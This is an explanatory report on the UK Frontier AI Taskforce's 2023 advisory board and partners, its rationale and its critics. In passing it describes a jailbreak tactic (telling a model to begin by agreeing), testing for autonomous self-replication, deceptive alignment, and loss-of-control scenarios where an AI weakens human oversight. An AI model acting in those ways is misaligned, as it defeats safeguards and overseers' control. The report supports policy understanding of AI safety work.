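# The expert advisory board and research partners of the UK Frontier AI Taskforce

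## The Taskforce and the people and organisations it named in autumn 2023

The Frontier AI Taskforce was a team inside the UK government that set out to test the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems for dangers to the public. It began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute that November, and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The Taskforce named a seven-member advisory board and eleven partner organisations in September and October 2023, in the weeks before the UK hosted the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The board included two prominent AI researchers and senior national security officials. The partners included AI safety non-profits, a cybersecurity firm and a biosecurity consultancy.

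### Origin, budget and place in government

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced an initial £100 million for the Taskforce on 24 April 2023. It was first named after foundation models, which are AI systems that developers train on huge amounts of text, images or other data so that they can do many different tasks. Safety was only part of the plan at this stage. In the UK government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, ministers wrote of "sovereign" national capability and wide adoption across the economy. They planned to spend the money on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services, and expected the first pilots within six months.

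The emphasis had moved by 18 June, when the UK government's press release *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* described safety research before the summit as a key focus for the coming months. Hogarth, the new chair, is a technology investor who founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and has co-written the annual *State of AI* report since 2018. By then, AI companies had promised the Taskforce early or priority access to their models. Without that access, its researchers could have tested little more than the public could.

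The government renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. Ministers explained twelve days later, in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), that the new name acknowledged the team's role in evaluating systems that could threaten public safety and global security. In the same statement, they still expected the Taskforce to pursue its older aims of strengthening the country's AI capability and finding uses for frontier models in the public sector. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that those two jobs stayed in the civil service when the Taskforce became an institute.

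The Taskforce was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had roughly 1,500 civil servants. Hogarth liked to call the Taskforce a start-up inside government, but the ordinary rules still applied, according to its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). DSIT's most senior official was accountable for the spending, DSIT ministers answered to Parliament, and the Treasury had the same controls over the Taskforce's money as over the rest of the department's. Hogarth reported to both the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary.

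DSIT lacked people with first-hand knowledge of the technology. When Hogarth arrived in June, the department employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience and had paused his PhD to join. On 12 September, Hogarth told a House of Lords committee that the core objective was "state capacity", by which he meant enough expertise inside government to assess AI systems without relying on the companies that build them (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Most of the spending so far had gone on recruiting researchers. He had ten, and was competing with private employers who offered some candidates ten times the pay.

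The Taskforce tracked its growth by adding up its researchers' years of experience at the frontier of AI. The total was 3 in June, 50 by early September and 150 by the end of October. This measure is crude because it rises with every recruit, regardless of how much of the week they work for the government. Yarin Gal, the first research director, kept his post as an associate professor at Oxford, and David Krueger of Cambridge came in to help scope the research programme before the summit. Even on a generous count, the team was very small for the job ministers had given it.

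### The terms the Taskforce used

In October 2023, the UK government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. *Frontier AI*, a government discussion paper for the summit, cited the large language models (LLMs) behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples. An LLM learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and so picks up other abilities, such as writing computer code. A model stops meeting the government's definition once better ones appear.

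The term was also contested, as the UK government's policy paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (November 2023) acknowledged. Officials had not settled its boundaries themselves. The discussion paper excluded powerful single-purpose systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, but the policy paper included such systems in the new institute's scope if their potential for harm was high.

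An evaluation is a systematic test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. In a behavioural evaluation, the tester gives the model a set of inputs and judges from the recorded outputs whether it has some ability or tendency. Testers have to work this way because developers don't write an LLM's behaviour line by line. They specify a learning process, which produces hundreds of billions of numbers that even they cannot read as a set of rules. No set of inputs covers every situation that will arise in use, so finding no problems is limited evidence of safety. The government therefore declined to treat its evaluations as pass-or-fail tests.

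Some evaluations measure uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a harmful task compared with other tools, such as a search engine. The comparison matters because a model that repeats what anyone can find on a public website adds little to the danger. Officials noted in the discussion paper that, for biological and chemical weapons, studies did not yet control for what people could already do with a web search.

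Red-teaming is testing in which people play an adversary who tries to misuse the system. Ben Brooks, then head of public policy at Stability AI, told the Lords committee about an event in Las Vegas in August 2023 where researchers sent hundreds of thousands of messages to language models to try to draw out unsafe behaviour. One common tactic is the "jailbreak", a way of wording a request so that the model ignores its safeguards. In 2023, instructing the model to begin by agreeing was often enough. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) describes evaluation and red-teaming together as ways to inform decisions about training, securing and releasing a model. It also describes a role for independent evaluators, who could check developers' claims.

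Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. This is difficult because nobody can completely specify a complex goal in code. Developers instead train a model to score well on a measure derived from human preferences, and the model learns the intended goal only approximately. This gap can cause unintended harm. The government's examples of misaligned systems already in use included recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content.

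Loss of control is the risk that people can no longer effectively constrain an AI system's behaviour. Officials described two ways this might happen. People might hand over more and more important decisions, because AI systems make them better or more cheaply, until it becomes too difficult to take those decisions back. Or a system might act to gain influence and weaken human control, which would require it to be disposed to do so and able to overcome countermeasures.

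Experts disagreed sharply about the risk of a permanent and catastrophic loss of control over AI. Many thought it very unlikely, and some argued that attention to it distracted from harms that AI was already causing. Many others thought it was a real possibility. Several of the people and organisations that the Taskforce chose had made this risk their main subject.

### The advisory board

The Taskforce announced its board on 7 September in its first progress report. The board appears in official papers as both the expert advisory board and the External Advisory Board.

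| Member | Post in September 2023 | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor at the Université de Montréal; founder and scientific director of Mila, the Quebec AI institute | Joint winner of the 2018 Turing Award for pioneering work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI |
| Paul Christiano | Co-founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit | Former head of the language model alignment team at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT |
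| Matt Collins | Deputy National Security Adviser for Intelligence, Defence and Security | 18 years in the civil service, including work on online harms and crime reduction |
| Anne Keast-Butler | Director of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency | Career in national security |
| Alex van Someren | Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security | Former entrepreneur and venture capital investor |
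| Helen Stokes-Lampard | Professor of GP education at the University of Birmingham; practising general practitioner (GP) | Former chair of the Royal College of General Practitioners and of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges |
| Matt Clifford (vice-chair) | The Prime Minister's joint representative for the AI Safety Summit; chair of ARIA, a government research funding agency | Co-founder of Entrepreneur First, which invests in start-ups |

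The entry for Stokes-Lampard differs from the progress report, in which the Taskforce described her as the current chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. Her employer, the University of Birmingham, called her the Academy's former chair when it announced the appointment, and so did ministers in their statement to Parliament.

Three of the seven members were serving national security officials and Clifford also held government appointments, so a majority of the board had roles in the government it was advising. Only Bengio and Christiano were AI researchers, and of the two, only Christiano had centred his career on alignment. The Taskforce promised further members "in due course" but named none in its October report. The board and Hogarth then moved to the AI Safety Institute, according to the UK government's 2 November press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

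### The partner organisations

The Taskforce named all its partners in less than eight weeks. On 7 September it announced partnerships with ARC Evals, Trail of Bits, the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for AI Safety. It said only that it would be "engaging with" the teams at Redwood Research and RAND.

In mid-October the government announced contracts with three companies, Advai, Faculty and Gryphon Scientific. Dean (2023) reproduced the details in *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks*. Carruthers (2023) wrote Advai's own notice, *Announcing Advai's selection for the UK Government's Frontier AI Taskforce*, dated 18 October. In its second progress report, on 30 October, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) added Apollo Research and OpenMined and counted Redwood and RAND among its existing partners, which brought the total to eleven.

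| Organisation | Date named | Type of body | Stated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals | 7 September | Non-profit that assesses catastrophic risks from AI | Assess risks "just beyond the frontier" before the summit |
| Trail of Bits | 7 September | Cybersecurity research and consulting firm | Study risks where cybersecurity and frontier AI meet |
| Collective Intelligence Project | 7 September | Non-profit that develops ways of governing new technology | Help to develop social evaluations of frontier models, through two founders on secondment |
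| Center for AI Safety | 7 September | Non-profit for AI safety research and policy support | Connect the Taskforce with the wider scientific community before the summit |
| Redwood Research | 7 September ("engaging"); a partner by 30 October | Non-profit for AI safety research | Support the same agenda as ARC Evals |
| RAND | 7 September ("engaging"); a partner by 30 October | Non-profit research institute | Support the same agenda as ARC Evals |
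| Advai | Mid-October | UK company that looks for weaknesses in AI systems | Research the vulnerabilities of frontier AI systems |
| Faculty | Mid-October | Applied AI company | Find how far LLMs can uplift a novice "bad actor", and how future systems may add to the risk |
| Gryphon Scientific | Mid-October | Life sciences research and consulting company | Identify the potential of LLMs to drive rapid progress in the life sciences |
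| Apollo Research | 30 October | AI safety organisation | Improve understanding of risks from loss of human control |
| OpenMined | 30 October | Non-profit that builds open-source tools for AI governance | Develop and deploy infrastructure for safety research across governments and research organisations |

Some of these organisations had experience closely related to the task. ARC Evals had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their systems before release for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly the ability to copy themselves, keep themselves running and adjust to obstacles without human help. Heidy Khlaaf, who was to lead the work at Trail of Bits, had led the safety evaluation of Codex, a code-writing model, while at OpenAI. Apollo specialised in deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. Faculty had a longer record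 in government work than in frontier safety. It had helped the National Health Service build an early warning system for COVID-19 and the Home Office detect online propaganda by the Islamic State group.

The word "partner" covered different arrangements. Advai, Faculty and Gryphon had contracts, while Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang of the Collective Intelligence Project joined the Taskforce temporarily, on secondment. The Taskforce published no separate task for Redwood, and it did not give the value of any agreement in either progress report. The dates in the table do not show when work began, since the Taskforce had already been working with Apollo when it announced the partnership.

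Some of the stated tasks are also vague. Gryphon's reads as a study of benefits to science, although the company's expertise included biodefence and the Taskforce listed biosecurity among the risks its partners understood. The timetable was also very short, because ministers wanted findings from the October contracts to feed into presentations and discussions at a summit two weeks away. The Taskforce planned ten-minute demonstrations there on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress.

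These lists leave open what the choices signalled about the dangers the UK government took most seriously and the experts it trusted to judge them. They also leave open how much the partners went on to shape the work, since a listed partner could have had a research contract or little more than a series of conversations with the Taskforce.

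## The case for the choices

Ian Hogarth defended the Taskforce's choices in writing on 7 September 2023, when he announced the board and the first partners, and again on 12 September, when he answered questions from the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. He mainly argued that the country needed independent tests of AI models quickly and had to borrow people who could run them. He also argued that AI researchers and the security services each had only part of the knowledge needed to judge the gravest risks.

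### Why companies should not test alone

Until then, the companies had mostly checked their own models. When OpenAI released GPT-4, then its leading model, it published a "system card" summarising its safety tests and explaining why it thought the release was appropriate. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had similarly examined how people might misuse AlphaFold. Hogarth told the Lords that both efforts were earnest, but he objected that the companies were "marking their own homework", which he thought untenable for such a powerful technology. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report, he concluded that "a neutral third party" had to develop the tests.

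This step is hard to fault. GPT-4 cost about $100 million to develop, according to Ben Brooks of Stability AI, and a company that has spent that much has a reason to interpret doubtful results generously. The company also decides which dangers to look for. After about a year of testing, staff at the Taskforce's successor, the AI Security Institute, wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that one reason to use outside testers is that they have no conflict of interest when choosing which risks to test for.

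A third-party tester need not be a government, since it could also be a university or a non-profit. Hogarth argued for a government tester by comparing AI with fertility treatment. Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, had reminded the committee that 12 years passed between the first successful in vitro fertilisation in 1978 and the law that regulated it. Hogarth replied that the country had managed that change well because its universities and public bodies understood the science. With AI, he said, leading researchers had left academia for companies such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which could pay for the necessary computing. He thought the state now had to build its own expertise.

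### Whether the skill was scarce

Hogarth quoted Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who had said in May 2023 that nobody in government could get AI right. The Taskforce was meant to prove Schmidt wrong, but Hogarth agreed that the state lacked the fairly specific technical knowledge it needed. He told the Lords that to judge how far a model could help with cyberattacks, testers need to know how to fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose) and how to extend its abilities in other ways. Testers without those skills may see only what the model does by default and underestimate what a determined attacker could get it to do.

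People learn to test large models by working on them, and few outside the AI companies had the chance. The Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report described a "compute divide", in which industry researchers had far more computing power than those in universities or the public sector. Hogarth introduced both ARC Evals and Trail of Bits by citing their people's earlier work testing AI companies' models, though he never stated outright that the experienced testers worked in a handful of organisations.

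The alternative, hiring such people, was slow. Hogarth called hiring the Taskforce's hardest challenge, because companies offered prestige and the chance to learn as well as higher pay. The summit was eight weeks away, and he expected a few companies to finish training much more capable models in the first half of 2024. Ministers had also set the Taskforce up to move quickly. They modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, which secured the UK's COVID-19 vaccines, and the government promised the new body the same "agility and delegated authority".

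Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge who gave evidence alongside Hogarth, disputed the shortage and said he felt "a little annoyed" to hear of it after advising the government for seven years. Some evidence supports his view. Both academics whom Hogarth announced in September, Yarin Gal and David Krueger, worked at British universities. BusinessCloud reported a government announcement that hundreds of people had applied to join the research team. *Update on the UK AI Taskforce and AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists an event about the UK's existing strengths in AI safety, planned for 11 October at the Turing Institute, among the preparations for the summit.

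Innes, however, largely agreed with Hogarth. She told the committee that most cutting-edge work was happening in industrial laboratories, and that she knew from her own time in a government department how hard it was to find people who understood it. As head of the Turing Institute, she had an interest in saying that the country already had the experts it needed, so her agreement carries some weight.

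The shortage was probably real for the narrow skill of testing the largest models and much less severe for AI expertise in general, and it eased within months. Hogarth (2024) reported in *AI Safety Institute*, his third progress report, that by February 2024 the new institute had hired 23 technical researchers and aimed to have 50 to 60 staff by the end of the year. Its team studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The state could evidently do its own testing, and the case for relying on outsiders was strongest in the first few months.

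Scarcity does not explain why none of the eleven partners was a university or the Turing Institute, although Innes told the Lords that her institute already worked with the defence and security services. The Taskforce recruited individual academics instead, and Hogarth gave no reason for this in either progress report. A university agreement might have taken too long, but that is a guess.

The models that Hogarth expected in early 2024 were a better reason to move fast than the summit, because the government chose the summit's date but did not control when companies would release the models. The summit also doesn't explain all of the hurry, since the Taskforce announced its partnership with OpenMined only two days beforehand, for research infrastructure that could hardly have been ready in time.

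### Whether the partners could be neutral

Several of the people the Taskforce chose had gained their experience at the companies whose models it would test. Heidy Khlaaf of Trail of Bits and Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI, and Jade Leung, who joined the Taskforce's staff in October, had led OpenAI's work on the governance of advanced AI. In their September statement to Parliament, twelve days after Hogarth called for a neutral third party, ministers described collaboration with industry as the "backbone" of the UK's approach to AI safety.

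Whether this is compatible with neutrality depends on the job. Suppose a former OpenAI employee helps design a test of whether models can write malicious software. If civil servants then run the same test on several companies' models, the designer has little opportunity to favour OpenAI. The risk of bias is much greater if the same person decides whether OpenAI's latest model is safe to release. Nearly all the tasks the Taskforce announced for its partners were of the lower-risk kind, such as studying a risk, developing an evaluation or building research tools. The government also refuses to treat its evaluations as pass-or-fail tests, which limits the harm a biased adviser could do.

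Continuing dependence on a company seems a more serious problem than past employment. An organisation that needs a developer's permission to test its next model has a reason not to embarrass that developer. The Taskforce was in this position because its access to models depended on promises from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, so although it was separate from the companies, it was not fully independent of them. Staff at the AI Security Institute later wrote that outside testers should verify companies' claims and also act as "a constructive partner" to them. A tester can do both for a while, but the two roles will conflict if a company objects to what the tester finds.

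The published safeguards were limited. Hogarth wrote that all appointments would follow DSIT's normal policy on conflicts of interest, and the department said it had chosen board members after "robust due diligence", The Independent reported. These assurances covered individuals, but neither progress report explained what partner organisations had to disclose about their work for AI companies or about the personal and financial ties that critics later questioned.

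### Joining AI research to national security

The argument about shared knowledge explains the board's unusual mix of people. An AI system that writes software well can also help criminals break into computers, and one that is good at biology could make a biological attack easier. The UK already had officials who had spent their careers guarding against these threats, but AI companies had been trying to work out the security implications of their products internally, without those officials' expertise. Hogarth told the Lords that the Taskforce was trying to "join those communities together".

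Neither AI researchers nor security specialists could do the work alone. If a model gives advice on growing a dangerous microbe, an AI researcher can find out how much more it will reveal with persistent prompting, but may not know whether the advice solves the problem that usually defeats would-be attackers. A security specialist may know exactly what that problem is, but be unable to discuss it with outsiders and have no practice at drawing out a model's hidden abilities.

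Later experience supports this reasoning. Staff at the AI Security Institute found that tracing how a model's abilities could lead to real harm often requires highly sensitive information about methods of attack and the people who might use them. State-backed testers can use that information in their evaluations. This is also the best reason for a government to do the testing, at least for cyber and biological risks. It is a weaker reason for a government to test for problems such as biased or unreliable medical advice, where little of the relevant knowledge is secret.

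Hogarth offered the board as evidence that researchers and security officials were coming together. He named two researchers, Bengio and Christiano, and two security officials, Keast-Butler and Collins, and said he thought the four had never sat on an advisory board together. He may well be right. Senior members can persuade their own organisations to cooperate, but testing a model takes specialists who can spend weeks on it, which the director of an intelligence agency will not do. Hogarth added that the Taskforce was also combining the two kinds of expertise in its day-to-day work.

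The board was also better suited to dealing with cyberattacks than with biological threats. Keast-Butler's agency deals with cyberattacks every day, but none of the seven members had a published background in biosecurity, so the Taskforce had to seek that expertise elsewhere in government or from partners such as Gryphon Scientific. AI researchers already had some links with the security services, and Innes described the Turing Institute as MI5's first public partner. The Taskforce was new in trying to apply such links to the most capable commercial models.

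### Security first, other matters later

When Baroness Harding objected that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, Hogarth asked for patience. He said the Taskforce was 11 weeks old and would announce more members. He added that people were giving briefings about potentially serious increases in some national security risks, and that delay could do harm. He called it "a sequencing challenge", and said the Taskforce would start with security while building up its capacity in other areas. He had learned from start-ups that a team tends to get nothing done when it tries to do everything at once.

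Hogarth denied that this meant neglecting ordinary people. He cited WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted more than 80 National Health Service trusts and, by his figure, caused £90 million of damage. The attack shows that patients suffer when computer security fails, but it did not depend on AI, so it isn't evidence that AI was making such attacks more likely. The Taskforce had only just begun to measure that effect. Hogarth also pointed to Helen Stokes-Lampard, whom he had brought onto the board early to represent the perspective of GPs whose patients arrive with a diagnosis from ChatGPT.

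Part of what he said proved true, as the staff did broaden fairly soon. The first group of partnerships already included the Collective Intelligence Project's work on social evaluations. In October, Rumman Chowdhury, who had helped lead that summer's public red-teaming event in Las Vegas, joined the Taskforce to work on the effects of AI on society. In February 2024, Hogarth announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, would lead the institute's research on the same subject.

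Hogarth's team did not, however, fulfil the promise about benefits. When Harding asked whether the Taskforce was concentrating on risks at the expense of opportunities, Hogarth said it could really start to think about the opportunities once it had got to grips with the dangers. But when the Taskforce became an institute, the work on opportunities stayed in the civil service.

### How supporters received the choices

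The warmest praise came from people with a stake in the project, so it is not independent evidence that the Taskforce chose well. Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, called the appointments a "huge vote of confidence" in the UK's standing on AI safety, according to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*. Bengio gave a more substantial reason for his support in a statement carried by BusinessCloud, saying that companies and investors had put huge sums into making AI more capable, while nobody had invested nearly enough in protecting the public. OpenMined announced its own role as a "strategic partnership" and listed the other ten organisations alongside it.

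The industry response was friendly. Brooks, whose company released its models for others to download and adapt, welcomed the Taskforce and particularly Hogarth's appointment. His one reservation was about where public money should go. He wanted the government to support that kind of open development as well, and noted that France had just committed €40 million to it. He did not criticise the people or organisations Hogarth had picked. The trade association techUK passed on the news and the Taskforce's appeal for more experts to its members, without taking a side.

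Many AI safety researchers were hopeful before they knew any of the names. Conjecture, an AI safety company, wrote in *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce* (2023) that the new body showed that the UK intended to lead on "keeping humanity in control" of increasingly powerful AI. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, said in *On the UK Summit* that he thought the Taskforce was building a very strong team despite government salaries and rules. He was less sure that it could show enough progress to keep its political support, or that it would do things that mattered.

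This side complained that the government was too cautious about the largest danger. *Update on the UK AI Taskforce and AI Safety Summit*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called it a shame that neither the Taskforce nor the summit addressed existential risk, the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Officials did avoid the phrase in their plans for the summit. But they put loss of control on the agenda, and the Taskforce had chosen Christiano and ARC Evals, both among the best known for working on that danger.

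## The objection that safety was defined too narrowly

The writers on LessWrong wanted the government to talk about extinction. Other critics, some of whom had advised ministers on AI for years, thought the government was already too preoccupied with catastrophe. They argued that "AI safety" could cover any harm AI does to people, but that the government used it to mean future disasters and threats to national security.

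Some officials did use "safety" in roughly that narrow sense. The advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body that promoted trustworthy uses of data and AI, met for the last time on 5 September 2023, two days before the Taskforce named its own board. According to the minutes, board members warned that the term "AI safety" was ambiguous, and staff answered that, for the Taskforce and the summit, "safety" referred to long-term frontier risks (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2023). "Long-term" was a poor description of the Taskforce's work on cyberattacks, since Hogarth was worried about models due within months. But the answer shows how colleagues in the same department understood the Taskforce's job.

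### Why critics wanted a wider definition

AI was already affecting people in Britain in ways that had little to do with frontier models. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* cited its use in predicting welfare fraud and analysing convictions for sexual crimes. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, had co-written a 2017 review of AI for the government. She told the Communications and Digital Committee on 17 October that regulating face recognition, a mature technology, mattered more to her than managing the risks of generative AI.

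A laboratory test of a model reveals little about harms like these. If a council buys software to select benefit claims for investigation, the damage depends on how often the software flags honest claimants, whether it flags some groups more than others, and whether anyone checks before the payments stop. Testers can find this out only by studying the council as well as the software. Hogarth later accepted the general point, writing in the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024) that many of the risks come from the setting in which people deploy a model rather than from the model itself.

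Neil Lawrence, the Cambridge professor, called for a sociotechnical approach, which considers a technology together with the people and institutions around it. His example was Wikipedia, whose reliability could not have been judged by examining its software alone. People had predicted that it would be the end of truth, he told the Lords, but most people now rely on it because dedicated editors follow established procedures.

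If this is right, the choice of advisers matters a great deal, because people tend to look for the dangers they know. The director of GCHQ would readily see a model that writes malicious software as a threat. Matt Collins had worked on online harms, but nobody on the board was known for studying discrimination, employment or the use of algorithms in public services.

The objection is weaker where critics treat national security as a remote concern. When the Lords committee asked about the next three years, Jean Innes of the Alan Turing Institute named mass disinformation, disruption to jobs and large-scale cyberattacks as her main short-term concerns. Cyberattacks were near the top of the Taskforce's agenda, while disinformation and jobs were much less prominent. The Taskforce was therefore narrow mainly in the kinds of harm it prioritised, and the complaint about far-off dangers applies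 more to its work on loss of control than to its work on security. Not all the critics distrusted security experts, either. Muffy Calder, a Glasgow computer scientist with a role in national security, told the committee that some security organisations' approach to AI was "impressive", and Hall agreed.

### Baroness Harding's questions

On 12 September, Baroness Harding used the comparison with fertility treatment against Hogarth. She pointed out that Mary Warnock, whose report preceded the UK's fertility law, was a philosopher, not a biologist, yet the Taskforce's board had no ethicist.

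Harding's comparison was fair, although the two jobs were different. Warnock's report was about what society should allow, while the Taskforce was trying to measure what models could do, and testing whether a chatbot can write a computer virus does not require expertise in ethics. But somebody has to decide which abilities to measure first and how much danger is acceptable. Hogarth had also just told the committee that his instructions were to build a team that could help the government find "the appropriate guardrails" for AI, and deciding where guardrails should go is partly an ethical question.

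She also noted that the board had nobody from civil society, such as charities or campaign groups. She and other peers had spent much of the previous six months on online safety, which she said was very much about protecting the most vulnerable people in everyday life. Later, she told Hogarth that he seemed to be building a "single-discipline task force" and that she struggled to see how AI researchers alone could produce guardrails.

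Hogarth replied that the security officials brought a different kind of expertise, and admitted that there was "a long way to go". This answers the literal charge, since machine learning and intelligence work are separate disciplines, but not her larger point, because neither profession represents the people whom AI systems might treat unfairly.

Helen Stokes-Lampard, the GP, was the only board member Hogarth could offer from outside those two fields. He seemed unsure that she would satisfy Harding, and asked whether she sounded like someone who would represent a different point of view. As a practising doctor, she did to some extent. But she had risen to the top of a profession, which is different from representing the public, and her experience would have helped little with biased recruitment software or face recognition.

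Hogarth does not appear to have announced any of the further members he had promised. The summary of the AI Security Institute's *Third progress report*, from early 2024, lists new researchers but no new board members. In May 2024, Hogarth thanked a board "including – but not limited to" Yoshua Bengio, Anne Keast-Butler and Collins, all original members. His wording allows for additions he never announced. As far as the public knew, the board still had no ethicist and nobody from civil society eight months after he asked for patience.

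### The expertise Lawrence thought the government had overlooked

Lawrence told the Lords that he was "very supportive" of efforts like the Taskforce, and he had pressed for AI projects with sponsors at the top of government. But he was annoyed that people took so little notice of what the country already had. The government was putting £30 million into a new hub for responsible AI, and a few years earlier had spent the same amount on a hub for trustworthy autonomous systems, run mainly from Southampton. He said he was "utterly confused" that so little of this came up in the media. He also thought the Taskforce's £100 million was getting a lot of attention for a small sum, given that UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder, had about £7 billion a year.

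His further criticism was that a central team of specialists can bring deep technical knowledge into government quickly but struggles to spread it further. Specialists who sit with the people doing the work understand the problems better, he said, which he had learned while helping to bring machine learning into Amazon's supply chain. He had also chaired a group that fed ideas to the Taskforce on behalf of DSIT. The group had worked with teams such as the call centres that handle the public's dealings with government, so that Taskforce staff could learn what people there were facing.

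None of the group's ideas concerned defence, and Lawrence wondered why the Ministry of Defence was not doing the security work, as its American counterpart was. This was the weakest part of his case, because GCHQ leads the defence of civilian computer networks in the UK, and its director was on the Taskforce's board.

Lawrence had been a member of the AI Council, an older advisory body, and interim chair of the CDEI's board. The government had closed both by the time he spoke. He was therefore hardly neutral about their value, but he knew better than most people what they had done.

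### The end of two advisory bodies

The AI Council had advised ministers since 2019 on subjects including national security, data ethics and skills. It met for the last time on 21 June 2023, three days after the government announced Hogarth's appointment. Members wanted its replacement to provide "critical challenge" and to include people of different backgrounds and viewpoints, according to its minutes (AI Council, 2023). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced the closure on 7 July in *AI Council* (2023), explaining that members' terms were ending and that a wider group of expert advisers would complement the Taskforce.

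The government closed the CDEI's board on 9 September, two days after Hogarth announced his own, and made no public announcement. The Record reported that the government changed the board's web page in a way that sent no email to subscribers. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Championing responsible innovation* (2023) publicly thanked the members on 26 September, after the press had noticed the closure. In his contribution to it, Lawrence argued that AI's problems were "fundamentally socio-technical" and needed expertise from universities, industry, government and charities.

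The department told The Record that it had appointed the CDEI's board for a fixed term and was now drawing on "a broader group of expertise". Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, gave Parliament the same explanation in October, according to Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2023).

The dates support part of this account. In January 2023, three months before ministers announced the Taskforce, Dunn (2023) wrote in *Edwina Dunn reflections from the CDEI Advisory Board* that Lawrence would take over from her as chair until September. In March, also before the announcement, the government promised to review the AI Council's role. Ministers therefore probably did not plan either closure from the start to make way for Hogarth's team.

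But a government can keep a board after its members' fixed terms end. The AI Council had lasted four years although its members' terms could run for no more than three, so ministers must have extended some terms or appointed new people. They had also renewed the CDEI's board in 2021, with a mix of continuing and new members, according to techUK. "There was certainly an option for the board to continue", a former member told Computer Weekly for its report *UK government quietly disbands AI ethics advisory board*. Lawrence said that nobody had discussed the decision with him beforehand. He must have known when his post would end, but apparently did not know that nobody would replace him.

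The government gave up some useful safeguards when it closed the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI). Its members had come through the standard public appointments process, and the CDEI's *Continuing to improve equity, diversity, inclusion (EDI)* (2021) shows that the Secretary of State made the final choice. The board published its agendas and minutes, and the CDEI's *CDEI Advisory Board* (2020) listed the members' interests. The new pool of experts did not go through that appointments process. A former board member told The Record that officials would instead contact a particular specialist when they needed advice on a project. Hogarth's two progress reports in 2023 described no open competition for places on the Taskforce's own board and did not promise minutes of its meetings.

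A standing board can also raise issues that nobody has asked about. At their last meeting, the advisers to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation told a minister, Sir John Whittingdale, that the framing of the summit might be divisive. They also worried that the "surge" of effort on the summit and the Taskforce would take staff away from work on telling the public how government uses algorithms. The Centre published the minutes of that meeting. An expert who advises on one project has fewer chances to raise such concerns, and the conversation may leave no public record.

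The pool was also slow to appear. Hall told the Lords on 17 October that she had heard nothing about it since the summer, although the government had said it would invite all the AI Council's members to join. Nine days later, Paul Scully, a technology minister, still described it in the future tense in an answer that appears in Parallel Parliament's *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023). He did not answer the questioner's other question, which was whether the Taskforce included anyone from the AI Council. None of the Taskforce's seven board members appears in the list of members for the Council's final meeting. However, Marc Warner of Faculty, a partner that had just won a Taskforce contract, had sat on the Council.

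The older bodies had weaknesses too. The CDEI had modest influence, and the former member who spoke to The Record complained that central government had not widely adopted its standard for disclosing the algorithms that public bodies use. The AI Council also had members from AI companies, including Lila Ibrahim of DeepMind. Work on present-day harms continued as well. The CDEI survived the loss of its board, and that October its staff were preparing a competition for ways to tackle bias in AI systems.

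Hall told the Communications and Digital Committee that the Taskforce's work was good, "but it is very narrow". When the chair, Baroness Stowell, asked whether the Taskforce should broaden its approach, Hall said that would be wrong. She sensibly proposed a new AI council that would "hold the Government's feet to the fire" across its whole strategy. She conceded that, as a former member of the old council, she "would say that". But she was right that a small team can reasonably specialise. The Taskforce's narrowness became a more serious problem because the government had closed the two bodies best placed to point out what it was missing.

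### What the Taskforce did about social harms

Hogarth had some answers to the charge that he had ignored society. He had announced the Collective Intelligence Project's work on social evaluations five days before Harding raised her objection, so it was not a concession to her.

His best answer was to appoint Rumman Chowdhury on 30 October. Chowdhury had led a Twitter team that worked on the ethics, transparency and accountability of machine learning, so she came closest to being the ethicist Harding had asked for. She was also one of the advisers the government had just let go from the CDEI's board, and she had attended the meeting at which the board questioned the government's use of the word "safety".

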